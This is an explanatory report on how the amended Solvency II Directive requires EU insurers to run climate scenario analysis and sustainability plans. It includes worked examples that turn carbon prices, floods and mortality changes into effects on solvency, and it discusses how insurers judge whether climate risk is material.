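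Under the second paragraph, an insurer with material exposure must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below 2°C and one in which it is "significantly higher" than 2°C. The word "significantly" was not in the 2021 opinion, under which an insurer could have compared 1.9°C with 2.1°C and learned very little. The legislators set no figure, so an insurer that chose 2.5°C might have to defend that choice to its supervisor. They also left "long-term" undefined. A horizon of fifteen years, the most that German insurers wanted EIOPA to require, would not contradict the text.

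The third paragraph requires the ORSA to include, at regular intervals, an analysis of how the scenarios would affect the insurer's business. The intervals depend on the insurer's climate risks but can't exceed three years. An insurer that included the analysis in its 2027 assessment could leave it out in 2028 and 2029 but would have to repeat it in 2030. An insurer that has never done the analysis might argue that its first isn't due until January 2030. The paragraph doesn't require the insurer to quantify the effects.

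The fourth paragraph requires the insurer to review its scenarios at least every three years and update them where necessary. As part of the review, the insurer must consider how well the tools and principles behind its earlier scenarios performed. This is difficult because nobody can check in 2030 whether a scenario for 2055 came true. An insurer could still check whether its flood model gave sensible results for the storms of the past three years, or whether the board changed any decision after reading the analysis. The legislators did not specify how to measure performance, so insurers and supervisors will have to agree on a measure.

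The last paragraph exempts small and non-complex undertakings from the scenarios, but not from the materiality assessment. DLA Piper explains that an insurer qualifies only if it has met certain risk-based criteria for the previous two financial years. The insurer notifies its supervisor, who can object. A supervisor with serious concerns about an insurer's risk profile can later stop it from using one or more of the lighter rules. EIOPA must report on the effects of the criteria by 31 January 2030.

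Some insurers will fall outside Solvency II. According to Mondaq's *Implementation Act Of The Amending Directive Solvency II*, the size limits below which the directive does not apply rise from €5.4 million to €15 million in annual premiums, and from €26.6 million to €50 million in technical provisions. An insurer below these limits can choose to remain under the directive, and its government can impose similar rules.

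An insurer's size is an imperfect guide to whether it needs scenario analysis. A small coastal mutual that meets the criteria, for example, has to report that its exposure is material but does not have to analyse how that exposure could affect it.

### Compared with the 2021 opinion

The legislators were stricter than EIOPA about whether and how often insurers do the analysis, and less strict about what goes into it.

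| Subject | EIOPA's opinion, 2021 | Article 45a | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Supervisors should expect scenarios from insurers | Insurers have a legal duty | Harder |
| Cooler scenario | Below 2°C, preferably no more than 1.5°C | Below 2°C | Softer |
| Hotter scenario | Above 2°C | Significantly above 2°C | Harder |
| Other temperatures | Allowed instead, if more suitable | Allowed only in addition | Harder |
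| Range of risks | Wide range of physical and transition risks | No such condition | Softer |
| Time horizon | Examples of 5–10, 30 and 80 years | "Long-term", undefined | Softer |
| Frequency | Less than yearly, with no maximum interval | At least every three years | Harder |
| Lessons from earlier scenarios | No provision | Review at least every three years | New |
| Small insurers | Scenarios in proportion to their risks | Small and non-complex insurers exempt | Softer |

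The directive leaves out both the opinion's preference for 1.5°C and its condition on the range of risks. The missing condition probably matters more, because without it an insurer with large holdings in oil and gas can satisfy the law by using an orderly transition as its lower-warming scenario. Supervisors can still cite the opinion, but the insurer could reply that the law requires less.

### Pandemics, plans and public statements

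The amended Directive will also require every insurer to consider in its ORSA possible developments in the economy and financial markets. Under Article 45(1a)(e), these include climate change, pandemics, "other mass-scale events" and other catastrophes, alongside interest rates, share indices and inflation. An insurer can no longer leave out pandemics, but it doesn't have to build a pandemic scenario or look ahead over any particular period. The Directive doesn't define "mass-scale events", so supervisors have grounds to ask about dangers that nobody had in mind in 2024. On biodiversity loss, it only required EIOPA to report by June 2025 on whether insurers assess their exposure.

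If its supervisor makes a reasoned request, an insurer must also analyse how wider economic threats could affect it and whether its own activities could create systemic risk. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt from such requests.

The plans under Article 44(2b) will probably take more work. Each insurer must draw up a plan with quantifiable targets for the financial risks it faces from sustainability factors in the short, medium and long term. These factors include social and governance matters as well as environmental ones, so the plan must cover more than climate. An insurer might, for example, aim to halve the share of its bonds issued by carbon-intensive companies by 2032. The plan commits the insurer to a response, which a scenario analysis need not do, and the insurer must publish its targets every year.

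These targets are meant to protect the insurer, but when setting them it must also consider the latest reports of the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, particularly on how the EU can meet its climate targets. If the insurer also publishes a transition plan under the EU's rules on corporate sustainability reporting, the two plans must be consistent. A subsidiary doesn't need its own plan if the group's plan covers it.

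Article 44(2b) does not exempt small and non-complex insurers, but their targets and actions need only be proportionate to their risks. A small insurer may therefore have to set long-term targets for a risk even though it does not have to analyse that risk's long-term effects.

The ORSA report remains confidential, but insurers must publish its conclusion on climate. Under Article 51(1b)(e), an insurer must indicate in its public solvency and financial condition report whether it has material exposure to climate risk and, where relevant, whether it has taken any action. It cannot withhold this as commercially sensitive. Small and non-complex insurers can leave it out in most years, but must publish a full report every third year.

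The indication need not give the size of the exposure, so an investor won't learn much from it alone. It should be more useful for comparing insurers. If one insurer declares no material exposure while its competitors on the same coast declare that they are materially exposed, analysts will have reason to ask why.

### From the Commission's proposal to national law

The European Commission promised in the European Green Deal, its environmental programme of December 2019, to build climate risk more firmly into prudential rules. On 6 July 2021, less than three months after EIOPA's opinion, it committed to requiring climate scenario analysis from insurers, and it proposed the amending directive later that year. The European Parliament adopted its position on 23 April 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on 5 November. They signed the directive on 27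 November 2024, and it entered into force on 28 January 2025.

The adopted text goes beyond the Commission's commitment of July 2021. In recital 7, the European Parliament and Council describe a commitment to scenario analysis, with no mention of plans with targets. The slow procedure gave insurers time to practise scenario analysis. When the duty takes effect, supervisors will have had EIOPA's opinion to work from for nearly six years.

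The directive binds insurers only through national laws, which member states must adopt by 29 January 2027 and apply from 30 January 2027. The Dutch government published a draft law for consultation on 9 January 2026. In Greece, the finance ministry set up an informal drafting committee that included the central bank and the insurers' association, according to Insurance Daily's *Ενημέρωση της ΕΑΕΕ για επικείμενες αλλαγές της αναθεώρησης του SII*.

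Germany combined the amendments with new rules on failing insurers in one bill (Bundestag, *Versicherungs-Sanierungs-Abwicklungs- u. Aufsichtsänderungsgesetz*, 2026). *Tankrabatt sowie Sanierung und Abwicklung von Versicherungsunternehmen* (Hausding, 2026) gave 25 September 2026 as the date of the parliamentary vote. A month later, the Irish law firm William Fry still described transposition as something member states had yet to do (*Solvency II Reform*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, the new duties will not apply to its insurers until the national law is in place, though their supervisor can keep applying the 2021 opinion.

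### The postponed standards

The legislators left the definition of an adequate sustainability plan to regulatory technical standards, which are detailed binding rules that EIOPA drafts and the Commission adopts. The standards were to set minimum methods for measuring sustainability risks and specify what the plans must contain, including timelines and intermediate targets. They were also to set out how supervisors assess the plans and which parts insurers publish. EIOPA had until 29 January 2026 to submit its draft.

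EIOPA published its *Consultation Paper on Regulatory Technical Standards on management of sustainability risks* in December 2024. It wanted to limit the burden on insurers. According to EIOPA's *Consultation on the proposal for Regulatory Technical Standards*, insurers would build their plans for managing sustainability risks into their existing risk management and link them to their transition plans.

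The Commission had planned to adopt the standards in the second quarter of 2026, but in a letter of 1 October 2025 to the EU's financial supervisory authorities, it included them in a list of 115 "non-essential" measures (European Commission, 2025). A&O Shearman's *EC letter to AMLA & ESAs on the de-prioritisation* reports that the Commission will not adopt any of the 115 before 1 October 2027. Where the law sets a deadline for a measure, the Commission proposes to amend or repeal the power to adopt it.

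EIOPA therefore stopped work before producing a final report. It explained why in *Q&A 3553* (2026), and repeated the explanation in *Q&A 3630* (2026) when someone asked that August where the overdue standards were. Between the two questions, on 15 July, EIOPA (2026) announced that it had delivered all the legal instruments the review required. That is accurate only when excluding the sustainability standards and two others that the Commission had also set aside.

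The postponement doesn't affect Article 45a, which applies without technical standards, and insurers must still draw up plans. They will have to set and publish targets from 30 January 2027, at least eight months before there are common rules on how to choose them. If the EU repeals only the power to write the standards, insurers will still have to set targets, but there will be no common rules.

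### The argument over simplification

Insurers had opposed the standards as an extra burden. Insurance Europe, the industry federation, argued in *Solvency II* (2025) that the existing rules on sustainability risk, which the EU had strengthened in August 2022, already worked, and that duplicating them would add costs without clear benefits. The GDV pointed out that EIOPA was consulting on new requirements just as the Commission proposed its first "omnibus" package to reduce companies' sustainability reporting. The association attributed this to the time it takes for a change in political priorities to reach the technical rules.

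Groups representing investors and savers took the other side. BETTER FINANCE (2025), a federation of such groups, supported EIOPA's proposal to include a long-term climate scenario in the plans after a materiality assessment, and wanted the work aligned with the ORSA. ShareAction, which campaigns for responsible investment, urged EIOPA to take a longer view of the risks and warned that the omnibus package could weaken disclosure. Europe's actuaries, many of whom would have to do the calculations, broadly supported the draft in AAE's *Consultation on the RTS for the management of sustainability risks* (2025) but raised some concerns.

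In *Managing climate risk while balancing calls for regulatory simplification* (2025), EIOPA favoured cutting red tape but wrote that simplification "cannot be at any cost", and it saw room for stronger guidance on long-term climate scenarios in the ORSA. The Commission sent its letter two weeks later. According to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026), EIOPA proposed in April 2026 to shorten thirteen sets of guidelines, including those on the ORSA, by at least a quarter where possible. It said the cuts were not meant to lower what supervisors expect.

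The complaint about duplication has some force for large insurers that already publish transition plans. It is weaker for any insurer that the omnibus package releases from public reporting, because the Solvency II plan might then be the only one it has to write. If the Commission wanted to save insurers work, it postponed the wrong thing, because it delayed the explanation of the duty but kept the duty itself. A large group may welcome the freedom this gives it, even if supervisors in different countries ask it for different things. But a small insurer without climate specialists will have to work out for itself what a quantifiable target for flood losses in 2045 should look like.

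## How is a climate pathway turned into an effect on an insurer's balance sheet?

An insurer works out the financial effect of a climate pathway in stages. Emissions and climate policy imply certain temperatures and carbon prices. Higher temperatures change how often homes flood, and carbon prices change what power companies earn. The insurer estimates how these changes affect its claims and investments, and then its own funds and Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Each stage needs an assumption, and in EIOPA's flood example the choice of method changed the result about as much as the choice of pathway did.

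### EIOPA's two invented companies

The procedure comes from EIOPA's *Application guidance on climate change materiality assessments and climate change scenarios* (2022), the optional guidance that followed the 2021 opinion. EIOPA wanted the guidance to cut costs for smaller insurers and make insurers' reports easier to compare. EIOPA (2022) announced the final version on 2 August and said it had also run a pilot exercise. Some feared that the guidance would become a de facto standard, and EIOPA replied that insurers should choose whatever approach best represented their business.

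EIOPA built the guidance around two invented insurers, one non-life and one life. EIOPA's December 2021 draft, *Consultation paper on Application guidance on running climate change materiality assessment*, contains detailed calculations for both. EIOPA considered 22 responses before finalising the text, so some figures in the final version may differ from the draft's.

For the non-life company, EIOPA averaged the accounts of insurers that were heavily exposed to natural catastrophes. It built the life company from smaller insurers whose investments might lose value in a low-carbon transition. This selection ensured that both companies would have climate exposures to report, so they can't show how common such exposures are. The non-life company mostly sells property, motor and liability insurance in Germany, the Netherlands, France and the UK. The life company mostly sells savings policies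 with a guaranteed minimum return in Spain, Portugal, Italy and France.

The arithmetic is easier to follow for a simpler, invented insurer that collects €100 million a year in premiums and expects to pay €20 million a year in flood and storm claims. It has own funds of €120 million and an SCR of €80 million, so its solvency ratio (own funds divided by the SCR) is 150 per cent. Its investments include €40 million of shares in carbon-intensive companies and €200 million of corporate bonds.

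### From the business to the materiality matrix

In the draft, the insurer first describes its business, including which products it sells, where it sells them and what it plans to change. These plans can determine how far ahead it needs to look. Although EIOPA's non-life company renews its catastrophe policies at short intervals, it examines the next 10 to 30 years because it wants to sell more property insurance.

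The insurer then lists the ways climate change could affect it, whether or not they seem important. Once the list is complete, it judges each item by how large its exposure is, how strong the effect would be and how likely it is. It can plot the results in a matrix of probability against impact, with a separate matrix for each time horizon.

EIOPA's example defined the short term as 1 to 5 years, the medium term as 5 to 10 years and the long term as more than 10 years. These periods fit business planning better than those in the 2021 opinion, but they allow an insurer to call a 12-year analysis long-term.

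The non-life company's main climate risk turned out to be flooding. The draft compared its flood and windstorm risks by country:

| Hazard | Capital requirement, € million | Expected impact of climate change / probability | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windstorm, Netherlands | 10 | Low / low | No |
| Windstorm, Germany | 9 | Low / low | No |
| Windstorm, UK | 2.5 | Low / low | No |
| Windstorm, France | 2 | Low / low | No |
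| Flood, Germany | 7 | Medium / medium | Yes |
| Flood, UK | 3.3 | Medium / medium | Yes |
| Flood, France | 1.4 | Medium / medium | Yes |
| Flood, Poland | 0.9 | Low / medium | Yes |

The company left its two largest risks out of the climate analysis and kept Polish floods. That makes sense if the aim is to find risks that climate change will alter, since EIOPA saw little evidence that warming would make European windstorms stronger or more frequent. But EIOPA expected new research to change that assessment, and a modest error about windstorms could cost the company more than a large error about Polish floods.

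The life company's main risk was in its investments. To assess this risk, the company started with the industry codes that insurers already report to supervisors for each asset. Of its €66.1 million of corporate bonds, 23.6 per cent came from companies in fossil fuels, utilities, transport or housing. Another 30.7 per cent came from banks and other financial companies, which could suffer losses on their own loans and investments. The company treated its bonds as materially exposed at every horizon, and its shares as materially exposed after five years.

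Industry codes can mislead because a wind farm and a coal plant may have the same one. EIOPA therefore also tried PACTA, an open-source tool that traces investments to individual production sites and compares the companies' planned output with climate scenarios. Under the industry codes, 20.7 per cent of the life company's shares were classified as fossil fuels. PACTA classified 21 per cent as power generation, probably the same holding, and attributed almost 80 per cent of the share exposure to low-carbon technologies. The company still considered its transition risk to be material.

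The same exercise produced a different result for the non-life company, which had only about €3.2 million of shares and corporate bonds in the directly exposed industries, around 5 per cent of its total assets. The company judged that exposure negligible but worth monitoring.

The simpler insurer is exposed to both floods and carbon prices. It might rate flooding as high probability and medium impact at every horizon, and a sharp rise in carbon prices as medium probability and high impact in the medium term. Scenario analysis doesn't require probabilities, but an insurer that uses this matrix has to estimate them first.

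### How modellers build the scenarios

For physical risk, EIOPA's draft used climate scientists' Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which describe future concentrations of greenhouse gases. The number in each name is the extra warming effect in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP2.6 assumes deep cuts in emissions and fits the Paris Agreement, while RCP8.5 assumes high emissions and no new policies to reduce them. Scientists feed a pathway into a general circulation model, which simulates the climate using the laws of physics, to project changes in temperature, wind and rainfall for each region.

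The RCPs do not describe society. Researchers later added five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which set out different courses for population, economic growth, technology and international cooperation. In one, countries cooperate and use less energy. In another, nationalism and regional conflict make it hard to cut emissions or adapt to warming.

Assessing transition risk requires more economic detail, such as carbon prices, oil prices and electric vehicle sales. The risk also depends on how abruptly the transition happens.

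The NGFS scenarios, published by a group of central banks and supervisors, combine the climate and the economy. The modellers start with a story about policy, such as governments cutting emissions steadily from now on, or delaying for years and then acting suddenly. They then use models of energy, land use and the economy to find the cheapest combination of technologies that meets the story's emissions limit.

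This search produces the carbon price, which is the price that would make companies and households choose that combination. It stands in for all climate policies, including bans and subsidies, so "€200 a tonne" in a scenario is not a prediction that governments will introduce a tax of that size. A climate model converts the remaining emissions into warming, and a macroeconomic model calculates the effects on growth, inflation and interest rates.

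The damage function enters between the temperature and the macroeconomic results. It converts warming into lost economic output. A simple one is

D = aT²

where D is the share of output lost, T is the rise in temperature in degrees and a is a constant. If a is 0.5 per cent, warming of two degrees costs 2 per cent of output and three degrees costs 4.5 per cent. Without a damage function, a world with no climate policy would look the most prosperous, because its figures would include neither the cost of cutting emissions nor the harm from warming.

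Replacing T² with T³ and keeping the same constant raises the estimated loss at three degrees from 4.5 to 13.5 per cent. Both formulas give 0.5 per cent at one degree, so modellers cannot tell which is right from the damage caused by the first degree of warming. This is one reason to doubt precise figures for a much hotter world.

An insurer can also learn little about its own claims from a figure for lost national output, because the figure doesn't show which of its customers live beside a river. It may help the insurer estimate tax revenues, and so the safety of government bonds, or how much insurance customers can afford.

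### From a carbon price to shares and bonds

According to EIOPA's draft, climate policy affects companies' revenues and costs, which change their profits and then their market value. An invented power company shows how a higher carbon price could reach the simpler insurer:

| Step | Calculation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The carbon price rises by €100 a tonne | The power company emits 1 million tonnes a year, so its costs rise by €100 million | It can't quickly reduce its emissions |
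| It charges more for electricity | It recovers €70 million | Its competitors face similar costs |
| Customers buy less, so output falls | It loses €10 million of profit | Customers respond no more strongly than this |
| Annual profit falls from €100 million to €60 million | The share price falls by 40 per cent | Investors had not foreseen the change and expect it to last |
| The insurer's €40 million of carbon-intensive shares fall by 40 per cent | The insurer loses €16 million | The power company is typical of the insurer's holdings |

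The same shock makes lenders more cautious, so they demand a higher spread, which is the extra interest a company pays compared with a safe borrower. When the spread rises, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. The loss is approximately the bond's value × its duration × the rise in the spread, where duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. The simpler insurer holds €200 million of bonds with a duration of five years, so a spread rise of one percentage point costs it about €200 million × 5 × 0.01, or €10 million.

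This treats all borrowers alike, though spreads would probably rise more for a coal producer than for a hospital operator. It also leaves out defaults. If the insurer holds the bonds to maturity and every borrower repays in full, the loss eventually disappears, but Solvency II requires the insurer to report the lower market value in the meantime.

The shares and bonds together lose €26 million, which reduces own funds from €120 million to €94 million. The solvency ratio falls from 150 per cent to about 118 per cent, so the insurer still meets its capital requirement.

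This result assumes that the SCR stays at €80 million, but in practice it would change too. The charge for share-price risk would fall because the insurer would have less money in shares, but downgraded bonds could attract a higher charge. Tax also makes a difference. If the insurer could set the loss against profits taxed at 25 per cent, own funds would fall by €19.5 million and the ratio would be about 126 per cent.

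Lawsuits can add to these losses. For this, EIOPA's draft used a method from the 2° Investing Initiative, the group that developed PACTA. It compares a company's emissions each year with a benchmark that fits a climate target and charges the company for the excess:

litigation cost = c × Σ(Eₜ − Bₜ)

Here Eₜ is the company's emissions in year t, Bₜ is the benchmark and c is the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm done by one tonne. The sum runs until the year of the lawsuit, after which the company is assumed to keep to the benchmark. A company that exceeded its benchmark by 100,000 tonnes a year for five years would owe €50 million at €100 a tonne.

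This assumes that somebody sues, that the court finds the company liable and that the court orders it to pay for the full harm from the excess. The fictional life insurer judged its litigation risk immaterial because it held few oil investments, but it still planned to reduce them.

### From rainfall to flood claims

Estimating the effect of physical risk on a non-life insurer takes more steps. Climate models estimate rainfall, and hydrological models use it to estimate the area and depth of floods. A formula then converts depth into damage to buildings. Modellers also call this formula a damage function, but it estimates the cost of a flood, while the NGFS damage function estimates the effect of warming on the whole economy. Finally, the insurer needs to know which damaged buildings it covers and how much its reinsurers will pay.

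Expected annual claims are roughly the number of damaging events a year multiplied by the average claims from each. If floods and storms become 25 per cent more frequent and each one costs 20 per cent more, claims rise by 50 per cent, because 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. The simpler insurer's flood and storm claims would rise from €20 million to €30 million a year. To get this figure, the insurer has to assume that it will insure the same buildings and that flood defences will not improve.

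The location of insured properties can matter more than the average risk for a country. EIOPA's draft advised insurers to check exactly where the properties they cover are and whether many are close together. A hundred insured homes spread across Germany are unlikely to flood at once, but a hundred in the same river valley may well flood together.

Reinsurance can hide or reduce the effect. If reinsurers pay half of the simpler insurer's flood and storm claims, its own extra cost is €5 million a year until the reinsurers raise their prices. EIOPA left reinsurance out of most of its calculations for simplicity, but acknowledged that reinsurance could make a large difference.

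The extra claims are also an annual cost, whereas the investment loss happens once. Not all of these claims appear on today's balance sheet. EIOPA's non-life company had technical provisions of €9.5 million for property insurance, of which €8.7 million was for events that had already happened and €1 million was the risk margin. The provision for future claims under existing policies was minus €0.2 million, because the company expected to receive more than it would pay out. Future warming can't affect events that have already happened, so these provisions are a poor guide to the risk in 2040, even though EIOPA used them to help judge whether the risk was material.

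### Three estimates of the same flood risk

EIOPA's draft measured the long-term effect mainly through the capital requirement. It estimated how much capital the non-life company would need for a single year of floods in the climate of 2030, 2040 or 2050. It used three methods:

| Method | Year | Cooler scenario, € million | Hotter scenario, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGFS Climate Impact Explorer | 2030 | 12 | 13 |
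| NGFS Climate Impact Explorer | 2040 | 14 | 18 |
| PESETA IV | 2050 | 20 | 28 |
| RMS catastrophe model | 2030 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| RMS catastrophe model | 2050 | 12.8 | 17.6 |

The draft gives two starting figures for these comparisons, about €10 million in its text and €11.5 million in one table. The lower figure is probably right, because the catastrophe model's results imply a starting point of exactly €10 million and the Explorer's changes by country also fit it better. From €10 million, the Explorer shows a rise of 80 per cent by 2040 in the hotter scenario, compared with 57 per cent from €11.5 million.

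The Climate Impact Explorer is a free website that shows how average annual flood damage changes in each country. For Germany in 2040, it gave an increase of 32 per cent under RCP2.6 and 78 per cent under RCP8.5. For Poland the increases were 70 and 271 per cent. EIOPA raised the company's flood capital requirement in each country by these percentages.

This shortcut works only if a once-in-200-years loss grows at the same rate as the average loss. EIOPA's figures can be used to check this, because the catastrophe model, from the risk-modelling firm RMS, calculates the two separately. In the hotter scenario for 2050, the average annual loss rose by 64 per cent, the once-in-75-years loss by 92 per cent, the once-in-200-years loss by 76 per cent and the once-in-500-years loss by 43 per cent. An insurer that scaled every flood loss by the increase in the average would therefore underestimate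 the once-in-75-years and once-in-200-years losses and overestimate the once-in-500-years loss.

The Explorer also kept the size and distribution of the economy as they were in 2005. It used one formula for flood damage worldwide, so it would calculate the same proportional damage for a German house and a Polish house in the same depth of water. EIOPA noted that some short-term changes could reflect natural variation in the climate, because the flood models used only a limited number of climate simulations. This may be why the UK's flood damage in 2040 was almost as high under RCP2.6 as under RCP8.5.

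PESETA IV, a study by the European Commission's research centre, gave much higher figures. Its cooler scenario for 2050 required more capital than the catastrophe model's hotter one. Much of the gap probably comes from economic growth. PESETA IV allowed for the larger economy of 2050, in which floods can destroy more property, while EIOPA ran the catastrophe model with today's insured property. A company that insures more property also collects more in premiums, so comparing PESETA's €28 million with the company's present own funds would be misleading.

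EIOPA also made a questionable choice of scenario. It used RCP4.5 as PESETA's cooler case and described it as staying below two degrees by the end of the century, but elsewhere in the draft it wrote that RCP4.5 would exceed the two-degree limit. An insurer that copied the example might not have a valid scenario below two degrees.

A catastrophe model lets an insurer enter data on its own buildings, down to individual addresses, but most such models require a paid licence. EIOPA used a sample from an RMS database, arranged to resemble the invented company's portfolio. Small insurers may find a free website more practical, even if they have to accept national averages.

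EIOPA also tried to reuse the British supervisor's 2019 stress test but gave up, because the test supplied figures only for the UK and the United States, and using its figures for heavier rainfall would still have required a catastrophe model. Reusing a scenario saves an insurer work only if the scenario was designed for the places where the insurer does business.

The simpler insurer can use the Explorer's result to drop the assumption of a fixed SCR. Suppose €10 million of its €80 million requirement is for floods, and that part rises by 80 per cent to €18 million. The SCR would rise to at most €88 million, and probably less, because the insurer's different losses are unlikely to peak together. With an SCR of €88 million and €94 million of own funds after the investment loss, its solvency ratio would be about 107 per cent. If it also paid a year of extra claims before raising its prices,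 own funds would fall to €84 million and the ratio to about 95 per cent, breaching the SCR.

Adding the effects in this way is probably too harsh, because they come from different scenarios. A sudden high carbon price is mainly a feature of scenarios with less warming, while flood damage rises most where climate policy is weak. The insurer should calculate a separate balance sheet for each scenario. It could still face some of both effects in a single scenario, since past emissions will cause further warming whatever governments do next.

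### From temperature to life insurance

For a life insurer, warming can change how many policyholders die and when. In its draft, EIOPA cited Carleton and colleagues' (2021) estimates of temperature's effect on deaths, but called the subject highly uncertain. The insurer has to adjust its mortality rates and recalculate its technical provisions.

Suppose the simpler insurer also sells life cover and expects to pay €10 million a year in death claims for the next 20 years. If mortality is 2 per cent higher throughout, it pays an extra €0.2 million a year. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, this adds about €3.3 million to its technical provisions and reduces its own funds by the same amount. If the increase begins only after ten years, both changes are about €1.5 million.

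EIOPA gave a similar reason for playing down the effect on its life company. It expected mortality to change only in the long term, when the cash flows from existing policies would matter less for solvency. This reasoning applies to existing policies but not to those the company will sell in the 2040s.

The invented life company had technical provisions of €88 million for savings policies, €5.5 million for term life insurance (which pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period) and €1.2 million for policies linked to investment funds. It found a material physical risk only in term life insurance, and only in the long run. Customers in Spain accounted for 84 per cent of those provisions and were 46 years old on average, compared with 62 for the Portuguese customers.

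EIOPA suggested breaking policies down by country and age because disease and heat do not affect everyone equally. Figures for the whole population may still be wrong for an insurer's own customers, because people who buy life insurance may be healthier than their neighbours or more likely to own air conditioning.

Some effects reduce an insurer's losses. An insurer that also sells pensions may recover part of the cost of higher mortality, and EIOPA expected deaths to fall as burning less fossil fuel made the air cleaner. The transition away from fossil fuels could therefore lower the value of a life insurer's bonds but also reduce its death claims.

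### From the result to a decision

The invented companies made tentative decisions. The life company would reduce its oil investments to bring its holdings more in line with the Paris Agreement. The non-life company hoped to insure more electric cars and fewer carbon-intensive activities, and considered buying property away from the Dutch coast. It also planned to revise the past claims patterns it used to predict future payments. EIOPA noted that higher flood requirements might lead an insurer to change its reinsurance.

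The simpler insurer could sell half of its carbon-intensive shares and hold the money in cash. In the carbon-price scenario, its total loss would fall from €26 million to €18 million, and its solvency ratio would be about 128 per cent instead of 118. It would give up the dividends and any gains on the shares it sold. The protection depends on selling before other investors expect the higher carbon price, because afterwards the shares would already have lost most of that value.

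The insurer has different choices for flood risk. It could raise premiums by 10 per cent, which would cover the extra €10 million a year if no customers left. It could also buy more reinsurance, insure fewer homes on flood plains or help customers protect their houses. Some of these measures would bring benefits within a year, while others might take a decade.

EIOPA accepted that decades-long scenarios were hard to reconcile with short business plans, and suggested that the ORSA might need "a new approach" for climate risk. An insurer can partly solve the problem by working backwards from the date of the loss. If it expects to need a different mix of customers by 2040 and can replace about a tenth of its property policies each year, it should start by 2030.

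## When may an insurer call climate risk immaterial?

An insurer may call climate risk immaterial if ignoring it could not influence the decisions of its board and staff. Under both the 2021 opinion and Article 45a, an insurer with no material exposure runs no long-term scenarios, so its board doesn't learn what a much hotter world or an abrupt transition would do to the business. From 2027 the insurer must still write a plan for its sustainability risks, but it won't have to test the plan against a scenario.

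The insurer itself decides whether climate risk is material, and it saves money if it decides the risk is immaterial. The supervisor sees the decision afterwards, in the ORSA report.

### The same floods, five answers

The legal test contains no number, so an insurer that wants one has to choose it. The simpler insurer from the flood and carbon-price calculations has own funds of €120 million. Suppose it treats a risk as material if the risk could cost more than 5 per cent of own funds in a year, which is €6 million, and expects floods and storms to add €10 million a year to its claims by 2050. Whether that is material depends on how it does the comparison:

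| How the insurer measures the risk | Extra cost, € million a year | Material? |
|---|---|---|
| In 2050, before reinsurance | 10 | Yes |
| In 2050, if reinsurers pay 70 per cent | 3 | No |
| In 2050, if reinsurers also raise their prices to recover what they pay | 10 | Yes |
| In 2050, before reinsurance, with floods and storms judged separately | 5.5 and 4.5 | No |
| Over the next twelve months | About 0 | No |

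Reinsurance also makes a large difference in practice. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, asked insurers about the heavy rain and floods of summer 2021, known as "Bernd". Primary insurers, which sell policies to the public and businesses, estimated their claims at about €9.4 billion before reinsurance and €2.4 billion after it. Assessing flood risk only after reinsurance would have left out about three-quarters of these claims.

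BaFin's figures also suggest that reinsurance covers a smaller share of losses as they grow. In an earlier survey, the same insurers had reported estimated losses of about €8.2 billion before reinsurance and €1.9 billion after it, so they kept 23 per cent. They kept about 42 per cent of the €1.2 billion that was later added to the estimate. One possible reason is that some had reached the limits of their cover.

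The €3 million in the table assumes that the insurer can still buy today's reinsurance at today's price in 2050. But insurers usually renew their reinsurance every year, and a reinsurer that pays an extra €7 million a year will want to recover it. For this reason, EIOPA warned in 2021 against dismissing physical risk because of current reinsurance. Its examples of climate risk also included natural disasters that weaken reinsurers or push them into default, in which case the insurer would lose its protection when it needed it.

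Splitting a risk into parts can make it seem immaterial, even without any assumption about the future. If an insurer applies the same threshold to smaller and smaller parts, eventually none of them will exceed it. EIOPA's *Consultation paper on application guidance on using climate change scenarios* (2021), the draft with the two invented companies, allowed insurers to assess German floods on their own instead of physical risk as a whole. This finer detail helps an insurer decide what to do, but the insurer should add the parts up again before it decides whether the risk is material.

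The time horizon matters as much as reinsurance. If the extra claims grow evenly from nothing in 2026 to €10 million in 2050, they pass €6 million around 2040. An insurer looking only ten years ahead would see them reach about €4 million. From January 2027 a one-year or three-year view will no longer be enough, because the European Parliament and Council have added a sentence to Article 44 that requires insurers to consider the short, medium and long term when they assess sustainability risks. But they did not specify a number of years, so an insurer could still argue that ten is enough.

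Multiplying a loss by its probability causes a different problem. In the carbon-price example, the same insurer lost €26 million on its shares and bonds, or 22 per cent of its own funds. If it puts the chance of such a carbon price at one in ten, the expected loss is €2.6 million and the risk looks immaterial. At one in four, the expected loss is €6.5 million and the risk is material. Nobody can tell whether the chance of a government decision in the 2030s is one in ten or one in four. Expected loss is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because an insurer holds capital against bad outcomes rather than average ones. Plotting size and likelihood separately in a matrix, as EIOPA suggested, at least shows a large loss even when it is unlikely.

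### What the board would want to know

The legal test handles some of these cases better than a threshold does. If the simpler insurer's reinsurers bear most of the extra flood claims, the cost of €3 million falls below its threshold. But its board decides every year how much reinsurance to buy and which homes to insure. A director who knew that flood and storm claims were likely to rise by half would probably ask how long reinsurers would keep paying for them. Ignoring the risk could influence the board's decisions, so the risk is material under Solvency II whatever the threshold.

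One weakness of EIOPA's test is that what could influence a board's decisions depends on what the board thinks its job is. Directors who plan three years ahead may sincerely say that nothing about 2050 would change their decisions, and their short planning horizon then becomes the reason for calling later climate risk immaterial. It is better to read the test as covering the decisions a properly informed board could take, including a decision to plan further ahead. The test's words "could influence" support this reading, though a supervisor may have to insist on it.

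The procedure is also circular. An insurer analyses scenarios only for material risks, but it can't know whether a distant risk is material without some idea of the future in which it would occur. An insurer can therefore drop a risk at the materiality stage because it is hard to quantify, even though that difficulty is what makes scenario analysis useful. EIOPA partly recognised this problem by asking insurers to look ahead even when they assess materiality.

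### When the finding is right, and when it is convenient

Some insurers have little exposure to climate risk. An example would be a company that sells one-year legal expenses policies to households across a country. It insures no property, and floods don't make its customers much more likely to sue. It has own funds of €20 million and holds €40 million in government bonds with a duration of one and a half years. If spreads on those bonds rose by one percentage point, it would lose about €0.6 million, or 3 per cent of its own funds, and it could soon reinvest the money elsewhere. Its board would learn almost nothing from two climate scenarios that run to 2050.

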